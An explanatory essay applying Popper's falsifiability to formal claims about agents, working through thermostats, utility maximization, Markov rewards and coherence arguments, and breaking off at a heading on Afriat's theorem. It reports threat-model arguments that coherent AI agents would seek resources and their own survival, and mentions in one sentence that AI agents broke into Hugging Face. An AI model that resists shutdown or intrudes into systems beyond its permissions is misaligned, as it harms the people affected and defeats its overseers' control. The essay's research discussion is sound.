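# How to test whether a formal claim about agents has content

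## What content means and three checks for it

An agent, in the loose sense that several fields share, is a system that takes in information and acts on it. Economists study people who choose, engineers study controllers, neuroscientists study brains, and computer scientists study programs. All of them prove theorems about how such systems behave, then restate the theorems in ordinary words, which more people read than the proofs. A formal claim is a theorem or definition about agents together with the plain-language reading its users give it.

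The content of a claim is what it rules out, so a claim that no possible behavior or system could violate has no content. One example is the claim that every agent maximizes some utility function, meaning some assignment of numbers to the ways things could go. Even a rock maximizes a utility function that gives one point for lying still and zero for anything else. Learning only that a system maximizes some utility function therefore doesn't tell us whether it is a chess program or a rock.

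Content matters because people use formal claims as premises. If every possible behavior satisfies a premise, the premise cannot help predict which behavior will occur. If the argument still yields a prediction, the prediction depends on some other assumption, which is worth identifying.

Three checks help show whether a formal claim about agents has content. The trivial-system check tests whether the claim also holds of a rock or something equally simple. The exclusion check lists the behaviors the claim rules out. The relabeling check tests whether an observer could make the claim true, or keep it true, just by renaming or regrouping things. All three checks require a few terms.

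### Policies, utilities and four test systems

A policy is a rule that gives a system's action, or the probabilities of its actions, for every situation the system could face. It covers situations that never arise, so two systems can behave identically for a year and still have different policies. A history is the full sequence of a system's observations and actions. The state is the current condition of the world, so a room at 20 degrees is in the same state whether the heater or the sun warmed it.

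A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, states or histories. A policy maximizes it if no other available policy gets a higher number, or a higher average when chance is involved. A reward function is a utility function that assigns a number at each step, based on the state or on the state and action, and adds these numbers up over time. Suppose a robot moves between a kitchen and a hall, and the state records only which room it is in. A utility function over histories can give 1 to "kitchen, then hall" and 0 to "hall, then kitchen". No reward function on rooms can do that, since both orders add up to the same total. So a claim about rewards may rule out a pattern of behavior that the same claim about utilities over histories allows.

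Four systems are useful for testing claims because each lacks something people usually mean by "agent". A rock does not respond to its surroundings, so its policy is always to stay put. A thermostat responds to the temperature it measures and corrects it, but does so with a single comparison. If a claim about planning or belief also holds for a thermostat, then the words "planning" and "belief" suggest more than the mathematics shows.

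A lookup table stores one response for every possible input history and computes nothing else. With two possible inputs per step, a table that covers 20 steps needs 2 + 4 + ... + 2²⁰ entries, or 2,097,150. Tables for longer tasks soon become too large to build, but the check only requires that they be possible in principle. A table can copy any agent that does not act by chance over the steps the table covers, so every claim about the agent's outward behavior during those steps is also true of the table. Only a claim about what happens inside them could be true of one and false of the other.

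Finally, a random policy chooses its actions by chance, regardless of what it observes. It has no purpose, but in a short run it may do anything, including what a purposeful system would do.

### What a theory forbids

The habit of measuring a statement by what it forbids owes most to Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), first published in German in 1934. Popper starts with basic statements, which report that a particular thing is the case at a particular place and time. For example, "There is a perpetual motion machine in this room now" is a basic statement that contradicts the law of conservation of energy. A theory is falsifiable if it divides all possible basic statements into two non-empty classes: those it contradicts, which are its potential falsifiers, and those it permits. In his chapter on falsifiability, Popper adds that a theory asserts only that its potential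 falsifiers are false, not that any permitted statement is true.

Popper then defines the empirical content of a statement as the class of its potential falsifiers. This class is empty for a tautology and contains all basic statements for a self-contradiction, and useful theories lie strictly between. Purely existential statements, such as "there is a white raven somewhere", also have no empirical content, because no list of places without white ravens contradicts them. In a note he attributes this to the lack of a bound, since a statement that something exists may become falsifiable once it also gives the distance within which the thing must be found. Many formal claims about agents have a similar form, asserting that there is some utility function, model or interpretation that the system fits. A common way to give them content is to restrict which functions or models are allowed.

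Popper's standard example of a theory with no content in this sense was psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* retells his case of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who jumps in to save the child. A follower of Freud can explain the first act by a repressed drive and the second by the successful sublimation of the same drive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* notes that the theory cannot make predictions because it can accommodate every form of behavior, even though this ability looks like its great strength.

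Content also comes in degrees, but counting potential falsifiers can't rank theories by content. Every empirical theory has infinitely many potential falsifiers, and Popper notes that these infinite classes all have the same cardinality. So he compares them by inclusion. One theory has more content than another if it forbids everything the other forbids and something else. He illustrates this with four imaginary laws. "All orbits of heavenly bodies are circles" forbids more than "all orbits of planets are circles", because it covers more bodies, and more than "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses", because a circle is a special ellipse. All three forbid more than "all orbits of planets are ellipses". But "all orbits of planets are circles" and "all orbits of heavenly bodies are ellipses" are not comparable, because each forbids something the other permits.

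Some theories also fit a certain amount of data whether or not they are true. Any three positions of a planet lie on some circle (unless they fall on a straight line), so it takes at least a fourth to contradict the claim that the planet moves in a circle. If a claim about agents has a million adjustable numbers, it may take a great many observations to contradict it.

When a theory's defenders add an assumption to save it from a falsifier, Popper accepts the addition only if the enlarged theory forbids more than before. His rule applies directly to claims about agents. A restoring assumption is a further condition under which a claim that ruled out nothing now rules something out. Its drawback is that it may be false of the systems people care about.

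Popper had more difficulty with probability. The hypothesis that a coin is fair rules out no finite series of tosses. A hundred heads in a row is very improbable, but the hypothesis even leads us to expect it eventually. Popper conceded that, taken strictly, probability statements have no empirical content. He saw that one could even "explain" the law of gravity as a lucky streak in a long enough run of pure chance. In reply, he proposed a rule of method, which scientists adopt by choice because logic does not require it. Under this rule, they should never explain a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents, so they should treat extreme improbabilities as if the hypothesis ruled them out.

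The same difficulty arises with random policies. Suppose a thermostat with two possible outputs gives the right one 20 times in a row. A policy that tosses a fair coin would match that record with probability 1 in 1,048,576. The record does not contradict the claim that the device is random, but any sensible observer would drop the claim anyway. It therefore helps to list the policies a claim excludes separately from the finite records it excludes. The claim "this device tosses a fair coin" excludes every other policy but no finite record.

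Having content also does little to show that a claim is right. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) imagine a tester who pays an expert for a theory, requires the theory to forbid something, and fines the expert if the forbidden thing happens. In their simplest case, someone draws a ball from an urn, the balls can have any of *n* colors, and the expert must declare at least one color impossible. An expert who knows nothing about the urn can pick that color at random. The chance of being fined is then 1 in *n*, whatever the urn contains, so the expert does not lose on average if the payment is at least an *n*th of the fine. They prove a harder version for unlimited data, in which the theory must forbid some continuation of every finite history. Even then, an ignorant expert can choose a theory at random in a way that makes it very unlikely ever to fail. (A different contract,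 which uses a stricter test than outright contradiction, does keep the ignorant expert out.) So a claim about agents that passes the exclusion check is worth testing, but the fact that it has not yet failed may mean little.

### The checks on a one-bit thermostat

As procedures, the three checks run as follows.

1. Trivial-system check. Write the claim down with its plain-language reading. Then try to construct whatever the claim asserts (the utility function, the model, the computation) for a rock, a thermostat, a lookup table and a random policy. Where the construction succeeds, the claim does not separate agents from that system.
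2. Exclusion check. Fix the set of possible behaviors or policies before looking at the claim. List the members for which the claim is false. Count them if the set is finite, and otherwise compare claims by inclusion, as Popper did.
3. Relabeling check. Find out which names and groupings the claim leaves to the observer. Take a system that ought to violate the claim and look for a renaming that makes it comply. Then take a system that satisfies the claim and see which parts of the reading survive when the names change.

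A very simple thermostat is enough to try the checks on. It receives one bit, cold or warm, and outputs one bit, heat or off. It has no memory, so only four deterministic policies are possible.

| Policy | When cold | When warm | Output depends on input | Maximizes some utility over input-output pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | heat | off | yes | yes |
| Reversed | off | heat | yes | yes |
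| Always heat | heat | heat | no | yes |
| Always off | off | off | no | yes |

The claim "its output depends on its input" is modest but informative, because it excludes two of the four policies. The claim "it maximizes some utility over input-output pairs" excludes none, because for any row of the table we can assign utility 1 to the two pairs in that row and 0 to the other two.

The second result changes if we add an assumption that restores content. Suppose the utility depends only on the output and has no ties. A maximizer then always gives the same output, so the claim excludes the normal and reversed policies. Measured by counting, it now has as much content as the claim about dependence, but it absurdly implies that a working thermostat is not a maximizer. If the assumption allows ties, the claim again excludes nothing, because a system that is indifferent between heat and off may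 do either. Another option is to fix the utility function before watching the device, assigning 1 to heating when cold and to staying off when warm. The claim then excludes three policies, but choosing that function requires knowing what the thermostat is for, which may be what we hoped to learn.

The claim "it heats when cold and switches off when warm" illustrates the relabeling check. As it stands, the claim excludes three of the four possible policies. If an observer may choose which of the two outputs counts as "heat", the reversed policy also passes, so the claim excludes only two. If the observer may choose separately for cold and warm occasions, all four pass. Even a device that never does anything then "heats" when cold, because the observer can count doing nothing as "heat" on cold occasions. Nobody would accept this for a thermostat, because touching the radiator settles what "heat"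 means. For words like "belief" or "computation", there may be no such independent test.

Popper discussed how a definition can protect a claim in physics from refutation. Some of his contemporaries held that the melting point of lead, about 335°C in his text, is part of the definition of lead. On that view, no experiment can refute the claim that lead melts at that temperature, because a metal that melts at another temperature is not lead. Popper proposed to forbid unannounced changes in how a term is used, and to treat an open change of definition as a new theory that must be examined afresh.

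The checks can give different answers, and the trivial-system check is especially easy to misread. "Its output never changes" is true of a rock, which shows that the claim is not specifically about agents. The claim still has content, because it excludes the normal and the reversed policy, and the exclusion check is the one that tests for content. A claim that survives a renaming can also have content. "Its output depends on its input" stays true when the names of the outputs are swapped throughout, and it still excludes two policies. But it can't be read as a claim about warmth or comfort, since a device with the same pattern might be opening and closing a drain.

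If its responses can be probabilistic, even this thermostat has infinitely many policies. Each is a pair of numbers, the probability *p* of heating when cold and the probability *q* of heating when warm, and the pairs fill a square. The claim that output depends on input excludes only the diagonal where *p* = *q*, which has no area. All the random policies in the sense above lie on that line, as do the rock-like ones. The claim that the device is more likely to heat when cold, *p* > *q*, excludes the diagonal and everything on one side of it, so it has more content by Popper's inclusion test. Comparing the excluded areas gives the same ranking here, but area, unlike inclusion, depends on the choice of scale.

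### Theorems, and what people take them to mean

A correctly proved theorem holds whatever happens, so by itself it excludes nothing and has no more content than "twice two is four". This is why a formal claim is defined here as the theorem plus its reading. The reading normally includes a statement that some real systems meet the theorem's premises, and that statement can be false.

Popper argued that the axioms of mechanics can be treated either as definitions, which no observation can refute, or as hypotheses about moving bodies. How people respond when an observation contradicts a prediction shows which they are doing, and the formulas alone do not. The same theorem about agents can therefore have content in one author's work but not in another's.

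One way a correct theorem can be uninformative is that its conclusion holds for every system. For example, "A thermostat with an accurate sensor maximizes some utility over input-output pairs" is true, but it is also true of a thermostat with an inaccurate sensor. Deleting the premises reveals the problem, because the conclusion still holds without them. The repair is to prove a stronger conclusion.

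In the other, no real system meets the premises. "A thermostat with an error-free sensor, no delay and unlimited heating power never lets the room fall below 20 degrees" has a conclusion with plenty of content, but no such thermostat exists. The repair is to weaken the premises, which usually means allowing a margin of error. For example, the theorem could assume a sensor that is off by at most half a degree and conclude that the room stays within two degrees of the target. Without such a version, the theorem does not show that a real thermostat will behave much like the ideal one, though it may be reasonable to expect so.

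### Whether a mathematical field needs the checks

Some researchers doubt that theories of agents should be tested against observation, at least for now. Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, writes about the research area of that name, which seeks a mathematical account of agency in the hope of making powerful AI safe. He compares it to computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute. Computation is the same whether a machine is made of silicon or brass, so once people had the right definition, they could prove results without examining any machine. He doubts that Alan Turing, in writing the field's founding paper of 1936, met questions that an experiment would have settled. He thinks agency is similar, in that researchers already have a lifetime's experience of agents and need to understand what they know rather than collect more data.

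In the longest reply under the post, a commenter objects that computation may be a lucky exception, since many intuitive notions have never been neatly formalized. The commenter argues that picking the one famous success as the comparison assumes what is in doubt, and adds that mathematics alone cannot settle to what extent people, or present AI models, are well described as agents. Another commenter compares the field to string theory, which studies energies that no laboratory reaches. A third thinks it may come to resemble the study of complex systems, where one can prove some neat things and has to simulate or observe the rest. On the other side, a commenter lists ideas that began in thought rather than in a laboratory, including information theory and Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, and points out that most experiments also lead to nothing.

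Altair makes some concessions in his answers. He had not meant "experiments" to cover every kind of contact with reality. He says he worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, but after a little over three years of work he does not have one yet.

The analogy with computability theory is a good one, and it supports the checks. Computability theory rules out many things, and it does so without experiments. For example, Turing's best-known result implies that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop. The three checks don't need experiments either. In the passages reprinted as *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper lists four ways to test a theory, and he puts examining its logical form, to see whether it is a tautology, before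 any empirical application. Altair's argument may excuse a young field from running experiments, but it does not excuse anyone from spending an afternoon working out what a definition rules out.

Researchers want to define a corrigible AI, one that lets its operators correct it or switch it off. One commenter more or less applies the trivial-system check to this definition, observing that an empty Python terminal seems to qualify because it does whatever anyone tells it to in Python. The check is useful because it shows that the definition is missing something, although the commenter finds it hard to say what.

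### What a claim that excludes nothing can still do

Popper never held that unfalsifiable statements are meaningless or useless. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his example of Copernicus's sun-centered system, which at first made no prediction that could have refuted it. Later astronomers found ways to test it. A claim about agents that has no content today might also become testable if somebody finds the assumption that restores its content.

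A formal claim that does not yet have content can still serve as a notation. Once people agree to write every policy as the maximizer of some utility function, they can ask what happens when the utilities change or a new action becomes available, and they can compare a thermostat with a trader in the same terms. Like map coordinates, the notation yields no predictions by itself.

A utility function can also describe a policy compactly, which gives the claim some content again. A thermostat that distinguishes 1,000 temperatures and has two outputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies, and writing one out in full takes 1,000 bits. "Heat below 20 degrees" takes far fewer. Most policies have no description that short, because there are fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ strings shorter than 900 bits, so fewer than one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ can be described in under 900 bits. Saying that a policy maximizes some utility function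 excludes none of them, but saying that it maximizes one that takes only 50 bits to write down, with the method of calculation fixed in advance, excludes nearly all. Everyone has to agree on the language first, because a language with a one-letter name for some bizarre policy would give that policy a short description too.

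## The claim that every agent maximizes some utility function

The claim that every agent maximizes some utility function goes back to a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. The theorem applies to any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, or axioms. A lottery gives each of several possible outcomes some probability.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
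- Transitivity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some lottery between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which of them it prefers.

For such an agent, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility, which economists call expected utility.

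The usual reason for obeying the axioms is that an agent who breaks them can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent for each improvement. Starting with an apple, this person pays to swap it for a cherry, then the cherry for a banana, then the banana for the original apple, and ends up three cents poorer. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump, and arguments of this kind coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) summarizes their conclusion: an agent that avoids all such predictable losses must be maximizing expected utility.

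Some people used this in an argument about AI. In a comment under Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah recalls a version he used to hear. It says that we will build superintelligent agents, and that because they will be rational, they will satisfy the axioms and we can model them as maximizing expected utility. It concludes that they will pursue things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and their own survival, and that this will kill us. The argument works only if "maximizes expected utility" rules out a great deal of behavior.

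### A utility function for a rock

In 2018 Shah pointed out that any system can be described as maximizing some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the system follows its policy at every step, and 0 to every other history. The system's policy then gets utility 1 whatever its environment does. No policy can get more, so the system maximizes this function.

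A rock maximizes a utility function, because we can assign 1 to the histories in which it lies still and 0 to all others. So does a robot that twitches according to a fixed program. That robot does nothing to prevent a breakdown, while a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to guard its motors and power supply. Both maximize a utility function, so knowing only that a robot maximizes one doesn't tell us which kind it is.

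Shah's version gives one point for each step at which the system takes the prescribed action, and adds up the points. The policy maximizes the total if all histories are equally long, but may not if their lengths differ. Suppose the policy is to switch the system off on the first day. A system that deviates from the policy once, stays on and then follows it for a year collects more points. Assigning 1 to a complete history if every action in it follows the policy, and 0 otherwise, avoids the problem.

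For a random policy that could produce any sequence of actions, the construction assigns 1 to every history, so the utility function is constant. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell ran into the same problem in 2000, when they studied how to infer a reward function from observed behavior. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behavior.

We could ban constant utilities, or ban ties more generally. Banning ties excludes every policy that really leaves something to chance, because such a policy gets an average of what the various fixed sequences would get, and so can be among the best only if those sequences tie. It doesn't exclude the rock or the twitching robot. Under Shah's function, any policy that does as well as the rock behaves exactly like it in every situation that comes up.

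None of this contradicts the theorem. Its continuity and independence axioms concern probabilities, and when the system and its surroundings are deterministic, the axioms require little beyond transitivity. If the outcomes are complete histories, the system produces only one, so we can rank that history first, and no second choice can conflict with it.

### Apples, bananas and cherries

A person who is never indifferent can choose between apple and banana, banana and cherry, and cherry and apple in eight possible patterns. Six of them fit a ranking of the three fruits from best to worst. The other two are circular, such as choosing apple over banana, banana over cherry, and cherry over apple. The claim that the person has a utility function for fruit excludes these two patterns.

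But suppose "an apple when the alternative was a banana" and "an apple when the alternative was a cherry" count as different outcomes. There are now six outcomes, and each appears in only one choice. If we assign 1 to whatever the person picks and 0 to whatever the person turns down, a utility function fits all eight patterns. The philosopher James Dreier calls this fine individuation and warns that it threatens to trivialize the axioms. He adds that nobody could reveal intransitive preferences by behavior alone, because the banana of the first choice and the banana of the second come at different times and may differ in other ways that matter. He proposes asking people whether they were making such distinctions. If they say they weren't, we can conclude that they are inconsistent.

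Fine individuation of outcomes is sometimes justified. John Broome describes Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. Yet he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. These preferences form a cycle if staying at home counts as a single outcome. But Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone mountaineering, and sees nothing cowardly in turning down Rome. He therefore regards these as two different ways of staying at home, and it seems unreasonable to call him irrational for caring about the difference.

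Broome answers that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice may make such a difference, but the mere fact that a cherry was on offer presumably doesn't, so the fruit preferences are still cyclic.

This restores the claim's content but gives up part of the axioms' appeal, which was that they seemed to demand only consistency and to leave people free to want whatever they liked. On Broome's view, the axioms rule nothing out until we have also decided what it is rational to care about, which we can't derive from the mathematics. Anyone who holds that reason sets no limits on what to want can't accept this approach. It is also hard to apply to a newly built machine, since we would have to know which differences could matter to it. Economists can test the claim more easily on spending data, because goods and prices settle what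 counts as the same option.

### A round trip through three cities

Treating outcomes as histories rather than states is much like describing fruit finely rather than coarsely. Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) describes a traveler who pays $50 for each leg of a trip from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco. This isn't odd if outcomes are whole histories, because the traveler may just like round trips. But if outcomes are states, and the traveler could have stayed put, the behavior looks like a money pump.

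We can work out exactly how much the switch to states excludes. We leave out the fares for now. The three cities form a ring, and each day the traveler either stays or moves on to the next city. A policy that depends only on the current city specifies one of two choices for each of the three cities, so there are eight such policies. The traveler collects a reward every day, and each day of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1.

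Suppose first that the reward may depend on both the city and the choice. Then, for any policy, we can give a reward of 1 for doing what it prescribes in each city and 0 for doing the opposite. All eight policies pass, for the same reason the rock did.

Now let the reward depend on the city alone, and require that it not be the same in all three. Call *V* of a city the highest total a traveler can collect starting from there. Then

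*V*(city) = *r*(city) + γ × the larger of *V*(city) and *V*(next city).

Today's reward is the same whether the traveler stays or moves, so the choice matters only for tomorrow. An optimal traveler stays if the current city has the higher *V*, moves if the next city does, and may do either if the two values are equal.

Always staying is optimal from every starting city only if San Francisco is at least as good as San Jose, San Jose is at least as good as Berkeley, and Berkeley is at least as good as San Francisco. All three cities must then have the same value, *V*, so by the formula they all have the same reward, (1 − γ)*V*, which we have ruled out. Always moving can't be optimal from every starting city either, by the same argument with the comparisons reversed.

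The other six policies pass. If the traveler stays only in San Francisco, a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere works. If the traveler stays only in San Francisco and San Jose, a reward of 1 in each and 0 in Berkeley works. Rotating the names of the cities covers the remaining four. Six pass because three cities can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and each ranking yields one policy. The two that fail correspond to the two circular patterns of fruit choices.

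The result changes if we judge the policy from only one starting city, say San Francisco. The policy of always staying now passes, because we can put the only reward in San Francisco, and what the traveler would do in Berkeley no longer matters. The policy of always moving still fails. It visits every city, so if it were optimal from San Francisco, it would also be optimal from the other two.

| Policies | Number | Reward on city and choice | Non-constant reward on cities, every start | Non-constant reward on cities, one start |
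|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| Stay in two cities | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Stay in one city | 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| Always move | 1 | pass | fail | fail |
| Policies excluded | | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Random policies mostly fail when we judge them from every starting point. A traveler who tosses a coin in two of the cities can be optimal only if each toss chooses between equally good places. This again makes all three values equal and the reward constant.

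A traveler who never leaves home fails to maximize anything because travel is free, so with unequal rewards some city is always worth leaving. If we bring back the fare and assume the traveler dislikes paying it, always staying passes from every starting city, because small differences between cities aren't worth the money. Always moving then fails even when the three cities are equally pleasant. This is the point of the money pump, but it depends on our assuming that the traveler cares about cities and money but not about traveling.

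The relabeling check shows that whether the claim excludes the round trip depends on how the states are described. Adding one bit to record whether the traveler has just moved turns the three states into six. A reward of 1 for having just arrived somewhere then makes always moving optimal again, and a reward for having just stayed does the same for always staying. Ngo points out that there are many such differences in real life. The traveler who gets back to San Francisco is a little older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip, so no one ever returns to exactly the same state. For the claim to exclude the round trip, somebody has to decide which of these differences to ignore.

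Restricting utilities to states also rules out goals that seem reasonable. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. A snapshot of the world may not show whether this has happened, because the records of earlier years may be lost. He credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

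So utilities over histories exclude too little, while utilities over states exclude some things we want to keep. The choice also matters for theorems about power-seeking, which can fail for utilities over histories. Ngo concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behavior and to talk instead about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgment. He later added that he was no longer confident his definitions of coherence were useful, though he stood by his overall argument. The ring doesn't depend on those definitions, and it supports his main point that the theorem doesn't determine how finely we should describe an outcome.

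### Sets of policies that no reward can single out

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. It is the standard kind of reward in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In the ring, Markov rewards excluded no single policy, but they do exclude some sets of policies.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) starts from the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learner, Bob, by choosing a reward function. One way to define the task is as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function captures the task if every policy in the set is optimal and every policy outside the set does worse.

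One of their examples has two states with two actions each, so there are four deterministic policies. Alice accepts the two that take different actions in the two states and rejects the two that take the same action in both. No Markov reward captures this. Suppose both acceptable policies are optimal. In each state, one takes the first action and the other takes the second, so both actions must be optimal there. But then Bob can take the same action in both states and still follow an optimal policy, which Alice rejects.

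The argument works for any number of states, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns it into an exact condition. A set of policies is the full set of optimal policies for some Markov reward if and only if we can describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state separately. Given such a list, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others makes exactly those policies optimal. Conversely, each action in a given state has the same value under every optimal policy, so the best actions in each state form the list.

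With this condition we can count what the claim excludes in the ring. Eight policies form 255 non-empty sets. The list can permit staying, moving or both in each city, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible lists, and Markov rewards can single out only the 27 matching sets. If the reward depends on the city alone, the number falls to 13, one for each way of ranking three cities with ties allowed. These figures assume that a policy must be optimal from every start.

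Some ordinary tasks fail the condition. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives the example "always go in the same direction". If a Markov reward makes going left everywhere and going right everywhere both optimal, then switching between them is also optimal. A Markov reward can also make a random policy optimal, but not the only optimal policy. For example, if playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then so is playing rock every time.

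The choice of starting state matters here as it did in the ring. Abel and colleagues compare policies only by the reward they collect from one fixed starting state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) retells one of their cases, in which Alice cares what Bob would do in a state that he never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state collect the same reward, so no Markov reward can rank one above the other. Abel and colleagues also prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks in which Alice ranks policies or stretches of behavior, and they give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

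As with the traveler, a richer description can allow the excluded behavior again. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that later work resolved a counterexample of this kind by constructing new states in a simple way. For instance, a robot that remembers which way it set out can receive a reward for continuing in that direction. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) returns to the two-state example and studies rewards that consist of several numbers instead of one.

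These results give the reward hypothesis some content, and they refute a strict reading of it. That reading requires a Markov reward, fixes the description of the states in advance and treats a task as a set of equally acceptable policies. The results don't help someone who has watched one deterministic system and wants to know whether it is an agent, because any policy that depends only on the state fits some Markov reward.

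### Where a preference for outcomes might come from

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, accepted Shah's construction but doubted that it undermined coherence arguments. She read them as claiming that if a system is goal-directed, expected utility is the right way to model it, not that every system has goals. Kosoy agreed that this claim is empty without further constraints, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions instead of abandoning the study of goals. Her reading seems the fairest account of what the theorem can do, and it leaves open why a system would have goals.

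Grace makes a bolder reply, in two parts. The first is that a claim can be informative without ruling anything out, as long as it makes some behavior less likely. That is correct, and the hypothesis that a coin is fair is informative in the same way. But applying this to utility maximization requires knowing how likely each utility function is, which the theorem doesn't tell us. If a system were as likely to want one exact series of twitches as to want money, learning that it is coherent would tell us very little.

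Grace's second point is that coherence concerns what goes on inside a system as well as what it does. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. An observer can always say that Alex wants exactly those twitches. But if Alex has real preferences that conflict, and it can notice the conflict and change itself, it has a reason to do so, and its behavior will change too. Grace compares two couples sitting in cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other can't agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are parked, but we expect the second to drive off eventually.

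Grace also describes an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for extra morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for coming only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. Perhaps it likes that sequence of deals, but if it wants its owner to have money and a good membership, it has a reason to change. Grace expects such a system to end up with a more consistent version of what it already wanted, and only rarely to end up valuing some elaborate sequence of actions. She thinks this would usually make it more goal-directed.

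This version of the claim does exclude certain combinations of preferences and behavior, but it assumes that we can identify preferences separately from behavior. In a comment under Grace's essay, Ngo objects that she doesn't say how, and that in a footnote she falls back on a system's tendency to act in certain ways. He compares utility to the "health points" of video games. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die of too much damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Daniel Kokotajlo replies that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had such points would still be a great advance. Ngo grants this for deciding whom to treat first, but not for designing an artificial liver, which requires knowing how livers work. His objection is weaker for a program that stores an explicit utility function, since we could look up its preferences.

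The pressure toward coherence may also be weak. According to AI Impacts, it changes a system only if the system can detect the inconsistency, stands to lose enough from it to make changing worthwhile, takes the loss as a reason to become coherent, and can alter its own preferences. Grace admits that humans have not become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. In the comments, she and Shah come to agree on most points. Both think coherence arguments may move a system from weakly having goals to strongly having them, though neither knows how strong the effect is. Shah grants that the argument works if we assume the system cares about something simple, but he denies that intelligence alone shows that it cares about anything.

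Shah made another concession when a critic argued that the appeal to histories works less well once we specify everything a system would do in other circumstances. He agreed that the claim is then no longer vacuous. That depends on what we specify. A policy is not enough, because Shah's construction fits any policy, including what it prescribes for situations that never arise. It would help to know how the system would choose between the same histories in many hypothetical lotteries, such as X for certain or an even chance of Y or Z. The same history would then appear in several choices, and those choices could violate the axioms. But nobody can observe them, because only one history ever happens, so we would have to question the system or look inside it. Shah added that someone who knows only that an AI is intelligent has no such information anyway.

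In 2026 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings on coherence Shah had criticized, replied that the objection misses how the argument works. He argued that most reinforcement learning scores later outcomes, so strategies that go in circles score poorly. Evolution does something similar, which in his view is why most organisms behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires. An agent could in principle prefer histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. As a practical example, he mentioned that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

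Another commenter answered that this argument has two parts. The first is that the agent cares about outcomes, for some reason that we have to supply. The second is that a very capable agent that cares about outcomes will behave in the worrying ways. The commenter wrote that Yudkowsky's remarks about training supply a good reason, but that they are a prediction about what developers will do and what training will produce, and no coherence theorem implies it. The commenter compares a play stock market run by high schoolers who don't care about ending up rich and want only to make prices match their favorite numbers, so they pass up easy profits. Someone else objected that such players would soon run out of money and leave the trading to more coherent ones. That is true in a market, but the objection again relies on a particular process that rewards outcomes.

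The added premise gives the claim testable content. How much it rules out depends on what the training measures. Suppose a trainer gives the traveler in the ring one point for each day in Berkeley. A traveler who always moves earns about a third of the possible points, so training should remove that behavior, as Yudkowsky expects. But if every training run starts in Berkeley, a traveler who always stays put earns every point, and so does one who would go to Berkeley from anywhere. To tell these two apart, the trainer has to start some runs in another city.

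## The claim that choices under a budget maximize a utility function

Economists can test a version of the same claim on shopping data. A shopper with a fixed budget faces known prices and buys a bundle, meaning a certain amount of each good. Receipts record the goods and prices, which makes it harder to explain away a cycle by redescribing the outcomes. If we also assume that more is better, some pairs of purchases fit no utility function.

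Suppose a shopper buys only apples and loaves of bread and spends $5 on each trip. On the first trip an apple costs $1 and a loaf $2, and she buys one apple and two loaves, written (1,2). On the second trip the prices are swapped, and she buys (2,1). On the first trip she could have bought (3,1) for $5, which is better than (2,1) because it has an extra apple. She chose (1,2) instead, so she prefers (1,2) to (2,1). On the second trip she could have bought (1,3) for $5, which is better than (1,2) because it has an extra loaf, so by the same reasoning she prefers (2,1) to (1,2). No utility function can give each of these two bundles a higher number than the other.

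Now suppose she buys (3,1) on the first trip and (1,3) on the second. Each time the other bundle would have cost $7, which she couldn't afford, so the choices don't conflict.

If she buys only whole apples and loaves and spends exactly $5, she has three options on the first trip, (1,2), (3,1) and (5,0), and three on the second, (2,1), (1,3) and (0,5). The claim excludes only one of the nine possible pairs of purchases, (1,2) followed by (2,1).

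### Afriat's theorem

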